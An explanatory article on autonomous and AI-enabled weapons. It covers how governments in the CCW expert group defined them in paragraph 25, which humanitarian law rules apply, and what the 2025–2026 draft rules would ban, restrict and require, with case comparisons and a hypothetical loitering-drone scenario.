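# International limits on autonomous and AI-enabled weapons, and why some scientists rank them below other AI risks

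## What autonomous weapons are and which law already applies to them

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, identify, select and attack targets without a human operator carrying out those steps. The simplest kind is the landmine, an old weapon that fits this definition because the soldier who lays it does not choose who steps on it. Newer kinds include naval guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically and drones that search an area for vehicles. Governments have discussed international limits on such weapons since 2013, mostly in Geneva. Some scientists who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) nonetheless rank these weapons below other AI risks.

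Autonomous weapons all work in much the same way. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then measure heat, shape, speed, sound or a radar echo. When the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of tank, the weapon strikes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the user therefore does not know in advance which person or object the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. These weapons do not need AI, because a fixed sequence of pre-programmed actions can be enough, according to *What are LAWS?* (the initials stand for lethal autonomous weapon systems) by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA.

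### The steps of an attack

To attack an enemy tank, people or machines have to find an object, identify it as a tank, select that tank rather than another, decide that attacking it is lawful and worthwhile, and strike. The table shows who or what performs each step with a remotely piloted drone, an autonomous weapon, and an AI decision-support system, which is software that proposes targets or courses of action to people but doesn't fire weapons itself.

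| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Autonomous weapon | AI decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The pilot searches the camera picture | Sensors search an area that a person chose beforehand | Software sifts images and signals |
| Identify | The pilot recognises a tank | The weapon matches the object to its target profile | Software labels the object a probable tank |
| Select | The pilot picks this tank | The weapon picks this tank | Software proposes the tank; a person accepts or rejects it |
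| Decide | A person judges this attack | A person judged at activation, for anything that might fit the profile | A person judges this attack |
| Strike | The pilot steers the drone in | The weapon fires or dives by itself | People use a separate weapon |

The "decide" row matters most for the law. The ICRC objects to saying that weapons make decisions, because a human always decides to launch them. But the pilot judges one tank at one moment, while the user of an autonomous weapon judges a whole class of objects, over an area and a period of time, before any of them has appeared. Decision-support software formally leaves the judgement with a person. The dispute over the targeting software in Gaza and Iran is about how much judging that person really does.

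Some weapons fit more than one column. A pilot may carry out the first four steps, for example, and the drone may then fly only the last few hundred metres by itself. The ICRC does not count such a drone as autonomous, because a person has already chosen the target, and it excludes self-navigation for the same reason. One product can also work in more than one mode, so its name is often not enough to classify it.

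### What is in use in late 2026

Automatic defences are the best-documented autonomous weapons. Close-in weapon systems on warships detect incoming missiles and shoot at them, and active protection systems on some armoured vehicles do the same against anti-tank rockets. According to UNODA, land-based missile-defence and sentry systems can also detect and engage targets by themselves. Militaries have mostly restricted how they use such weapons. The ICRC reports that they usually use them against missiles, radars or warships, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. It adds that many of the weapons are fixed in place, and that an operator almost always watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and armies have used them with far fewer restraints.

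In a working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) expects machine learning to extend autonomous targeting to more kinds of targets and places, because it lets a weapon process several streams of data at once and recognise objects in changing surroundings.

Loitering munitions are the most obvious place to look for autonomous weapons already in use. They date from the 1980s and carry a warhead, circling over an area until an operator or the onboard sensors locate a target. Makers' claims about them can go beyond what documented use shows, as with Russia's Lancet-3. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, noted that combat footage appears to show the Lancet-3 hitting artillery and rocket launchers but does not show it going after camouflaged targets. It also noted that Western experts in February 2024 doubted both how automated the drone was and whether it could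 reliably recognise objects. Footage is weak evidence of autonomy anyway, since a hit looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target. The developers of the Tyuvik, a light Russian attack drone whose serial production began in May 2025, claim less autonomy. The institute's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* quotes their description, in which an operator determines the target and the drone then strikes it on its own.

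Ukrainian forces commonly divide the work this way too. Their main attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small craft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera. Russian jamming fills the radio band with noise, which cuts the pilot's link to the drone. With what Ukrainian soldiers call "last-mile navigation", the pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone the rest of the way, even if the link is lost.

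The guidance seems to improve accuracy greatly. The most widely quoted figures come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, FPV drones hit their targets 10 to 20 percent of the time without the guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it, so one or two drones can often achieve what otherwise takes eight or nine. But CSIS drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in a high figure. Nobody tested the two kinds of drone side by side under the same conditions. A large improvement is therefore more certain than its exact size. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100.

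The number of drones that carry such modules is less certain. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukrainian output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025. In March 2025 Breaking Defense (2025), a trade news site, counted roughly 10,000 AI-guided drones, or 0.5 percent of purchases, but said the true number might be much higher. It also reported an analyst's estimate that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of that year's drone purchases, or about a million drones, though Ukraine had published no target. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

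These machines automate single functions, such as recognising or tracking a target, and few are fully autonomous weapons. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that they typically do not find, select and engage targets independently.

It is uncertain whether any weapon in the war has gone further and picked out people to kill. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reported in August that Ukrainian investigators had recovered an Nvidia computing module from a drone's wreckage, with object-recognition code still readable. If the account is right, the drone took the step that campaigners have warned about. But such code could be used either to choose a target or to follow one that an operator had already marked, so its presence alone does not show whether the drone or an operator chose. In a joint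 statement the same month, quoted in The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "dangerously close", not as something that had already happened.

### The rules that already apply

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, apart from those on mines. Autonomous weapons are still subject to international humanitarian law (the laws of war), which limits how wars are fought and who may be harmed. The countries in the main forum for talks on these weapons reaffirmed this in 2019. Three rules of humanitarian law come up repeatedly.

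Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. For an autonomous weapon, compliance depends heavily on how stable the target's status is. A warship is a military objective by its nature and will still be one in an hour, but a hotel is one only while troops are staying in it. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the signature of an enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to set off, with one that looks for the utility trucks enemy soldiers have taken over, which fleeing civilians may also be driving. People are even harder to classify, because their status can change within seconds and a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it.

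Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Destroying one army lorry does not justify bringing down an occupied block of flats. The judgement depends on where and when the attack happens, because the same lorry may stand in an empty field in the morning and next to a school at noon. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know that place and time when activating it.

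The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, a crew that sees children walk up to the target must stop the attack if it still can. In the ICRC's view, a self-deactivation device does not satisfy this duty by itself. The rule may require an ordinary weapon instead of an autonomous one if using it is feasible and would let a person step in before the strike.

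The ICRC derives a general test from the three rules. An attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and at that moment the person must be able to foresee that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. This is feasible for a patch of open sea over an hour, but nobody can do it for a large city over a week. A weapon is therefore more likely to pass the test if it is used in a small area, for a short period and against few types of target. A weapon whose behaviour its user cannot predict or explain fails the test, and the ICRC likens using one to firing blind.

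This strict reading comes from an organisation that campaigns for a new treaty, and the ICRC acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins. Governments also disagree on a related point. Austria and Pakistan regard human control and judgement as an implicit requirement of existing law, while the United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply with it (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026).

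Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, also requires its parties to determine, before a new weapon is used, whether it would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use, so they must be able to anticipate how it will behave. A change that alters how the weapon works calls for a new review. This is a problem for software that keeps learning, because each update to how it selects targets could require another review. Each state also reviews its own weapons under its own interpretation of the law, so two states could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone. This is one reason the ICRC thinks reviews cannot replace common rules.

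### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Governments have looked for common rules mainly within the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose main text contains general provisions. Separate protocols limit specific kinds of weapons, including mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and blinding lasers. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. A binding agreement on autonomous weapons could be another protocol.

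The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. Both sides of the present debate can cite its record. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) presents this as proof that a ban can work before a weapon spreads. The parties also restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, but most states still found them too weak on mines that a person sets off, and in 1997 they banned those mines in a treaty outside the CCW.

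The parties to the CCW put autonomous weapons on its agenda in 2013 and began informal expert meetings on them in 2014. In 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which writes the draft rules. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the group is open to all parties and also admits other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups. Like the CCW, it works by consensus.

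The parties' main decision-making meeting, the Review Conference, is held about every five years and last took place on 16–21 November 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the conference from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The parties instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

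## Which weapons count as autonomous

The description of autonomous weapons that governments now use is in paragraph 25 of the report that the expert group adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. They call it a "characterization" and treat it as a working tool, because many of them did not want to settle a legal definition before any negotiations begin.

### How the wording changed

Most of the wording was already in the expert group's (GGE on LAWS) December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025). The law professor Aurel Sari quotes the adopted sentence in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

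| December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|
| "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" | "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" |
| "can identify, select, and engage a target" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" |
| No mention of death in the main sentence | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
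| "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |

The change to "operating together" affects which parts belong to the weapon. Under the older wording, a part counted only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station would not count as part of the weapon.

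Britain and others complained that "functionally integrated" had no settled meaning. The UN expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, replaced it with simpler words that in his view meant the same, according to a machine-made transcript of the 31 August debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Sari doubts that they do. In a military network, one machine's camera may spot a tank, a computer elsewhere process the picture, and a third machine fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. These parts operate together even if nobody designed them as a unit, so it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance.

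The three verbs are cumulative, so a weapon must identify, select and engage a target to qualify. "Engage" means attack, and there is little dispute about it. The other two verbs have caused years of disagreement, which Sari traces in the working paper on target selection. The November 2024 draft had "identify and/or select". In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify", reasoning that selecting a target includes identifying it, but the word returned in December because some delegations saw two separate steps. Fewer weapons qualify when they must perform more steps by themselves, so delegations that wanted broad coverage saw the extra verb as a possible loophole.

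The group never agreed on what "identify" means. The most common meaning is matching sensor readings to a stored target profile. But Sari finds that delegates have also used it to mean merely detecting an object, recognising one particular target that a person picked earlier, writing the target profile, which is done by people, and making the legal judgement that something is a military objective.

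The words "capable of" matter most for the scope of the paragraph. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out the group's working understanding on the last day of the talks. He said that the test is what a system is capable of doing, regardless of the purpose of its design or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those two criteria but had not adopted them.

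China had made one of these proposals four days earlier, asking to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate worried that a device built to mark targets or light up a battlefield might in extreme circumstances hit someone and so count as a lethal autonomous weapon. The chair replied that armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose, such as the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be very effective against tanks. This reply is persuasive for weapons, but less so for China's example of a device that is not meant to hit anything.

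The words about loss of life came out of a separate dispute. The chair had first proposed "with lethal force", which Israel, Greece and South Korea supported. Panama objected that a civilian may lose a limb in an attack and survive, and that the laws of war protect people against both injury and death. Switzerland suggested just "force", and the United States was open to that.

The final phrase refers to a result, even though the chair had argued on 31 August that nobody knows the result until the weapon has fired. His recorded understanding resolves most of this conflict by applying "capable of" to the manner of engagement too, so a weapon has to be able to kill but does not have to do so each time. In the December draft, sub-paragraph (b) adds that a lethal weapon still counts when it only injures people or destroys objects, so a drone that wrecks an empty tank is covered. Belgium warned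 that a lethality test could leave out cyber weapons and "less than lethal" ones.

In the last row, programming the weapon does not count as intervention under either version. A supervisor with a stop button probably makes no difference either, because the weapon can still complete the attack without intervention if the supervisor does nothing.

### When a person has already picked the target

Sub-paragraph (a) separates autonomous weapons from guided ones. Under its first sentence, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the potential targets or their characteristics in advance. Without this rule, hardly any weapon would count, since people nearly always write the target profile.

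The second sentence, added to the draft in March 2026, excludes a weapon if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets themselves. According to the chair's recorded explanation, such a group is one that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation. If the machine chooses what to attack within a class of targets, the weapon still counts as autonomous.

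Norway had applied this distinction to examples on 1 September, according to another United Nations transcript. It would not count as autonomous a weapon aimed at one vehicle with a known licence plate, or at "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". But it would count a weapon sent after enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, because they do not form one group in space and time. That last example is hard to reconcile with the chair's explanation, since the attackers did pick out all three people. The chair recorded his reading three days after Norway gave its own, and his explanation does not mention scattered targets.

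Delegations also argued about the delay between choosing a target and striking it. If a drone circles for six hours after an attacker picks a target, the target may have moved next to a hospital before the strike. Ireland pointed out that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon travels. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if the attackers had also determined the circumstances of the strike, and the chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement".

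Turkey objected that this would classify loitering munitions and fire-and-forget missiles as autonomous weapons even when a person had chosen the target. Singapore added that nobody who launches a torpedo can set the exact moment it will hit. Britain preferred "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack", while Israel held that the essential question is who determines the target. Turkish and Israeli firms make loitering munitions, including the Kargu-2 and the Harpy, so a broad exclusion suits both countries. The objection about torpedoes is still good. The chair's recorded explanation covers who must pick the target group, but not how long that choice remains valid.

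### Six borderline cases

**An anti-vehicle mine** probably falls outside the description. It can kill without anyone operating it, but a simple pressure fuse only reacts to weight and does not compare one object with another. Sari reports that delegations widely regard mines as outside the description, partly because the CCW already has a protocol on them. Mines whose sensors respond only to the magnetic or acoustic signature of a tank are less clear. Such a mine matches an object to a profile, which is identification in the most common sense, and nothing in the description's main sentence exempts it.

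**A ship's automatic gun** counts as autonomous. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, can search for targets, track them, fire and check the result without an operator's help. It was built to stop missiles, but it can also engage aircraft and so kill their crews, and its defensive purpose is irrelevant under the chair's test. Britain argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets but does not select them by its own reasoning, and Czechia asked the group this August not to include missile defences. Their concern is easier to meet because counting a weapon as autonomous does not ban it, but only subjects it to whatever restrictions the rules contain.

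A drone that its pilot has locked onto one tank does not count as autonomous, because a person chose the specific target. This exclusion covers the last-mile guidance common in Ukraine. A drone that can also hunt for targets on its own is harder to classify. It meets the capability test, but the exclusion still applies in any attack where a pilot picks the target. The most natural reading is that the same drone can be autonomous in one attack and not in another. A commander can apply that reading, but an official who has to review the drone before the army buys it cannot, because there is no attack to assess yet.

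**A drone sent to hit any tank in an area** counts as autonomous and is the clearest of the six cases. The Harpy already attacks radars this way. It searches an area, compares the emissions it picks up with a library of hostile signatures, and attacks a match without human confirmation.

A swarm counts as an autonomous weapon if someone sends it to attack any tank in a valley, even if scout drones only find the tanks and other drones only strike them. The description covers a combination of weapons, and Brazil and Pakistan accepted the words "operating together" because they cover systems spread over several machines. If the attackers instead pick out one convoy and the drones divide its vehicles among themselves, the swarm does not count under the chair's explanation. Bangladesh disliked that result and wanted people to determine each target within the group. It is also unclear what belongs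 to a swarm, for example whether a distant radar that feeds it data is part of the weapon.

**Software that only recommends targets** falls outside the definition because it does not engage them. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies peace and conflict, read an earlier draft the same way. A draft from August 2024 covered systems that "support the accomplishment of these tasks", but the group dropped those words three months later. If the software passes its targets straight to a weapon that fires without approval, the two together may form one autonomous weapon. If a person approves each target after looking at it for only a few seconds, the software and weapon probably stay outside the definition, because its main sentence sets no minimum for how much thought an intervention takes.

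### Rival definitions

Governments and organisations have drawn the line in very different places. The table applies four descriptions to the six cases.

| Case | Paragraph 25 | ICRC | United States | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | Probably outside | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Ship's automatic gun | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Drone locked onto one tank | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |
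| Drone sent to hit any tank in an area | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Swarm with the same orders | Inside | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Software that only recommends targets | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The ICRC has the broadest definition. An older version, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, covers "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning selecting and attacking targets. It has no lethality test, so it covers weapons that would maim people as well as those that would kill them. It also includes many weapons that armies have used for decades, which is why the ICRC wants different rules for different kinds of weapons rather than a ban on all of them.

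The ICRC could nonetheless accept the narrower text. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the July draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged governments not to reduce its scope. The main sentence of that draft did not yet mention loss of life.

The American definition, in a Pentagon directive of 2023, is nearly as broad. It covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive distinguishes these from "semi-autonomous" weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This distinction is close to the exclusion in paragraph 25 and keeps out most homing missiles. The United States told the expert group in 2025 that a person firing a missile that locks on after launch generally expects it to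 find the intended target. Sari notes that such a missile moves towards autonomy if its user lets it strike any member of a class within a search area. The definition suits a country with large stocks of guided missiles. Its breadth also places little restriction on the United States, because the directive regulates autonomous weapons and does not ban them.

China's definition is by far the narrowest. In a 2018 position paper, it listed five characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any point in its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the definition excludes every case in the table. A drone that hunts only tanks, for example, is excluded because it discriminates between targets.

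Military powers might accept a ban sooner if it started with the worst weapons, but a ban on these terms would require China to give up almost nothing, because few commanders would want a weapon that they could not recall or keep away from their own troops. China could still build drones that find their own targets. Its proposal of August 2026 was less extreme but had a similar effect, because a maker could describe a tank-hunting drone as designed to destroy vehicles and not to kill people.

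An older scheme sorts weapons by the position of the human. With a person "in the loop", the weapon attacks only on that person's command. With a person "on the loop", it attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With the person "out of the loop", nobody can step in. The scheme is easy to grasp but fits hard cases poorly. A pilot who locks a drone onto a tank is in the loop, but is out of it a second later if jamming cuts the link. Someone who watches forty drones at once is nominally on the loop, but might manage to stop only one. The scheme is therefore convenient for governments that want to present supervised weapons as under human control. Paragraph 25 depends instead on what the machine can do by itself and on who picked the target.

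### Agreement on words

In the post on paragraph 25, subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", Sari judges the text a mixed success, detailed but with key questions unresolved, including how broadly it applies. Read literally, the phrases "capable of" and "operating together" could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon just because its data might at some point reach one. States might then have to give the sensor the legal review Article 36 requires for new weapons, and Sari finds it unclear whether anyone intended this.

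The chair was more satisfied, telling governments at a preparatory meeting a week later that the characterisation "ensures a common understanding" of the weapons under discussion, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The record of the talks only partly supports this. Turkey joined the consensus but declared that it regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to later change. The cases above rely heavily on the chair's own explanation, which was a spoken statement and is not part of the main sentence. No delegation challenged the explanation before he suspended the meeting, but silence in the last hours of a three-year mandate is weak evidence that everyone shared his reading.

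Some delegations defended the loose wording. Ireland thought it futile to seek a watertight text before negotiations, and Ukraine pointed out that the laws of war leave even basic notions undefined. France added that a weapon outside the description is still subject to those laws. These points are fair for a non-binding text, but they would carry less weight if governments attached binding prohibitions to paragraph 25. Each state would then classify its own weapons, and a state that wanted to exempt its loitering munitions could argue that its operators had picked a "specific group of targets".

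## What the draft rules would ban, restrict and require

The draft rules take a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons outright and restricting how militaries use the rest. A warship's automatic missile defence, for example, would almost certainly stay legal, with conditions on its use.

Switzerland told the expert group on 3 September 2026 that it would judge the final text partly by whether it kept this logic, according to a United Nations transcript. France concluded the following week that the text did. Governments disagree more about what to ban. The expert group's drafts ban only what the laws of war arguably forbid already, while the ICRC would also ban every autonomous weapon that targets people.

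### The December 2025 draft

The rolling text of December 2025 details what such rules might contain. Governments had accepted its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole text did.

The GGE on LAWS draft would ban all use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, or are otherwise impossible to use lawfully. A drone that attacks anything warm might be an example, since it cannot distinguish a soldier from a nurse.

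A separate rule bans the use of an autonomous weapon in an attack if the weapon's effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. This is close to the ICRC's foreseeability test. The result depends on the situation, so a tank-hunting drone might be allowed in an empty desert but banned in a city.

The draft would also bar states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy those afterwards.

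For all other autonomous weapons, the draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it. The most concrete is to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Limiting the number of engagements contains the damage if the software is wrong, since drones with the same fault can all make the same mistake.

The weapon must also not change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, for example through machine learning during the mission. A drone sent to attack tanks may not switch to lorries if it finds no tanks. Users should be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" give it a built-in way to destroy or disable itself. The "and/or" is a large concession because a self-disabling mechanism alone would be enough, and a timer that ends the mission after two hours would not let anyone stop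 an attack after one.

The draft also says that before a weapon reaches a battlefield, states should review new weapons and significant modifications for legality, test them in realistic simulations, and train the people who will use them. They should also reduce bias in the data and automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement. The draft affirms that people and states cannot transfer responsibility to a machine, and it requires states to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

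The bans and the core duties on accountability use firm language, but nearly all the practical measures begin with "should". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots objected to this in March. Its *Box IV* (2026) asked governments to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the introduction to the measures on testing and review, because the coalition wanted those measures to become obligations too.

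### What governments cut in September

The set of elements that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 is weaker than a draft from June. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, compared the two and found many safeguards missing from the adopted text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and named Russia and the United States among the states responsible. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but France, which was content with the outcome, listed several of the same gaps at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to a United Nations transcript.

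In the table, "probably kept" means that neither France nor Human Rights Watch counted the item among the losses.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that nobody can use lawfully | Ban on use | Kept |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use in those circumstances | Dropped |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain" | Dropped |
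| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | Changed to "control and human judgement" |
| Target types, duration and area | Limits | Probably kept |
| Number of engagements | Limit | Dropped |
| Changes of mission by the weapon itself | Only with human intervention | Dropped |
| Deactivation | Timely shutdown and/or self-destruction | Probably kept |
| Legal review of new weapons | Recommended | Kept, under each state's own obligations |
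| Legal review of modified weapons | Recommended | Dropped |
| Testing | Realistic simulations | Weakened |
| Accountability | General duties and practical steps | General duties kept, practical steps weakened |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard | Dropped |

The limits on target types, duration and area have some support outside this text. The expert group had called for limits on targets, duration and scope three years earlier, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

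The chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because of a problem with its verb. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked making existing obligations look optional. He left the subject to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal, and Armenia had wanted the text to deal with weapons that end up in the wrong hands. The chair's reasoning makes sense for a non-binding text, but the result is odd because the elements condemn the use of a weapon that nobody can use lawfully, yet no longer contain a provision against building or selling it.

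The ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit was a greater loss, because users of autonomous weapons do not know exactly what the weapons will hit. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not make the attack's legality depend on foreseeing the weapon's effects. The United States called the provision redundant because another provision already required lawful use. Austria found the objections hard to understand, saying that the provision fully reflected existing law and had been in the text for a long time without complaint.

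Israel's objection has some support in the text of Additional Protocol I, which neither Israel nor the United States has joined. The protocol forbids attacks with weapons whose effects an attacker cannot limit as it requires, and it does not mention anticipating those effects. But it is difficult to see how anyone could limit effects without at least roughly anticipating them. The Israeli and American objections also conflict, because the provision could not both add a new requirement and only repeat existing law.

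The group also dropped a requirement that had been added only after December. The June draft required that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain the workings of their autonomous weapons to a sufficient degree. Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, such as recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour for "traceability". Turkey objected that absolute predictability is unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for that. The final report contains none of the four terms. With about a day and a half left, the group may have lacked time to agree on definitions, though it had Nottingham's to start from.

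At the very end of the talks, the group seems to have removed the rule against a weapon changing its own mission. On the afternoon of 4 September, Turkey was still saying that it read the rule as allowing weapons to perform autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human had authorised earlier, according to a United Nations transcript. The text that the group adopted that night no longer contained the rule.

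Human Rights Watch adds that the final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, and that it refers only to international humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law. The narrower reference matters if police or border guards acquire these weapons, because human rights law governs most of their work.

Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States called the same week a success, but said the group ran out of time on some subjects, including when and how to review modified weapons. Both accounts can be true. Governments had reserved the right to reopen anything, but when a delegation waits until the last week to object to an old provision, others have a much harder time saving it.

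### Three phrases for the human role

Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control." Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36 coined it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch Time Killer Robots* (2021) called for a treaty to make such control a general obligation whenever anyone uses force. The ICRC also used the phrase during the Review Conference, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026).

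The word "meaningful" is supposed to exclude a person who merely presses a button. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation, told the expert group in its *General statement* (2024) that a person needs to understand the context and have the mental and physical capacity to engage critically with what the system suggests or does. It warned that armies could otherwise add oversight that is "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" only in name, which would make a weapon look lawful without working as a safeguard. That criticism applies to the campaigners' own phrase as much as to the alternatives, since governments have never agreed on a definition of it.

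The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from the Pentagon's 2023 directive, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise such judgement. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the assessment it leaves to operators is a human one, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS*. But people can exercise judgement before launch and then be unable to intervene. The word "appropriate" also lets the required level vary by weapon, and in practice the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for its own weapons.

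The rolling text's phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is a compromise. It includes the control that campaigners want, and "context-appropriate" gives armies the flexibility that the United States wants. Under the text, the purpose of the human role is to keep the weapon's use and effects lawful. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked delegations whether this wording meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the system acts. Italy's summary of the adopted elements suggests that they could, since it described the human role as exercised "directly or indirectly".

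In September 2025, Pakistan proposed a useful way to distinguish judgement from control. Hankyoreh 21 reports that, under the proposal, judgement means answering legal questions, such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Control means being able to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

The change of word order in September therefore matters. In "human judgement and control", "human" naturally applies to both nouns, but in "control and human judgement" it applies only to judgement. Portugal and Pakistan worried that a machine might then exercise the control by itself. A government could, for instance, count software that keeps a drone inside its search area as control. Human Rights Watch and France nonetheless read the adopted text as requiring human control, and the chair presented it as a requirement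 on how people use these weapons. The new order gives a government room to argue that control need not be human, but it doesn't settle the question in that government's favour.

### A drone that searches for two hours

A hypothetical case shows why these phrases matter. At noon, an officer sends a drone to destroy any armoured vehicle it finds in a square of farmland, six kilometres on each side. Reconnaissance shows that enemy tanks are in the area and that the villages are empty. The drone carries one warhead and can search for two hours before it disables itself. Jamming cuts its radio link after ten minutes. At 1.40 pm, it finds a tank next to a farmhouse that a family has just returned to.

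The drone counts as an autonomous weapon, but it is not inherently indiscriminate, because it can aim at tanks. The December ban on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit is harder to apply. A car at 50 kilometres an hour can cross the square in about seven minutes, so the officer can tell little from the noon picture about who is there at 1.40. If fighting had closed every road, the officer could be much more confident.

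The mission complies with most of the specific restrictions in the December draft. It has one type of target, a time limit, a defined area and a single engagement, and the drone's self-deactivation is enough to meet the shutdown requirement, which is worded "and/or". The draft contains no figures, so it does not settle whether two hours or 36 square kilometres is too much, and the officer could comply with every restriction on the list and still kill the family.

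The mission probably meets the standard set by the American phrase. The officer used recent information to judge the targets, the place and the time, and if the drone works as its tests predicted, losing the link changes little. An officer who had not checked for civilians, or did not understand how the drone recognises tanks, would not meet the standard.

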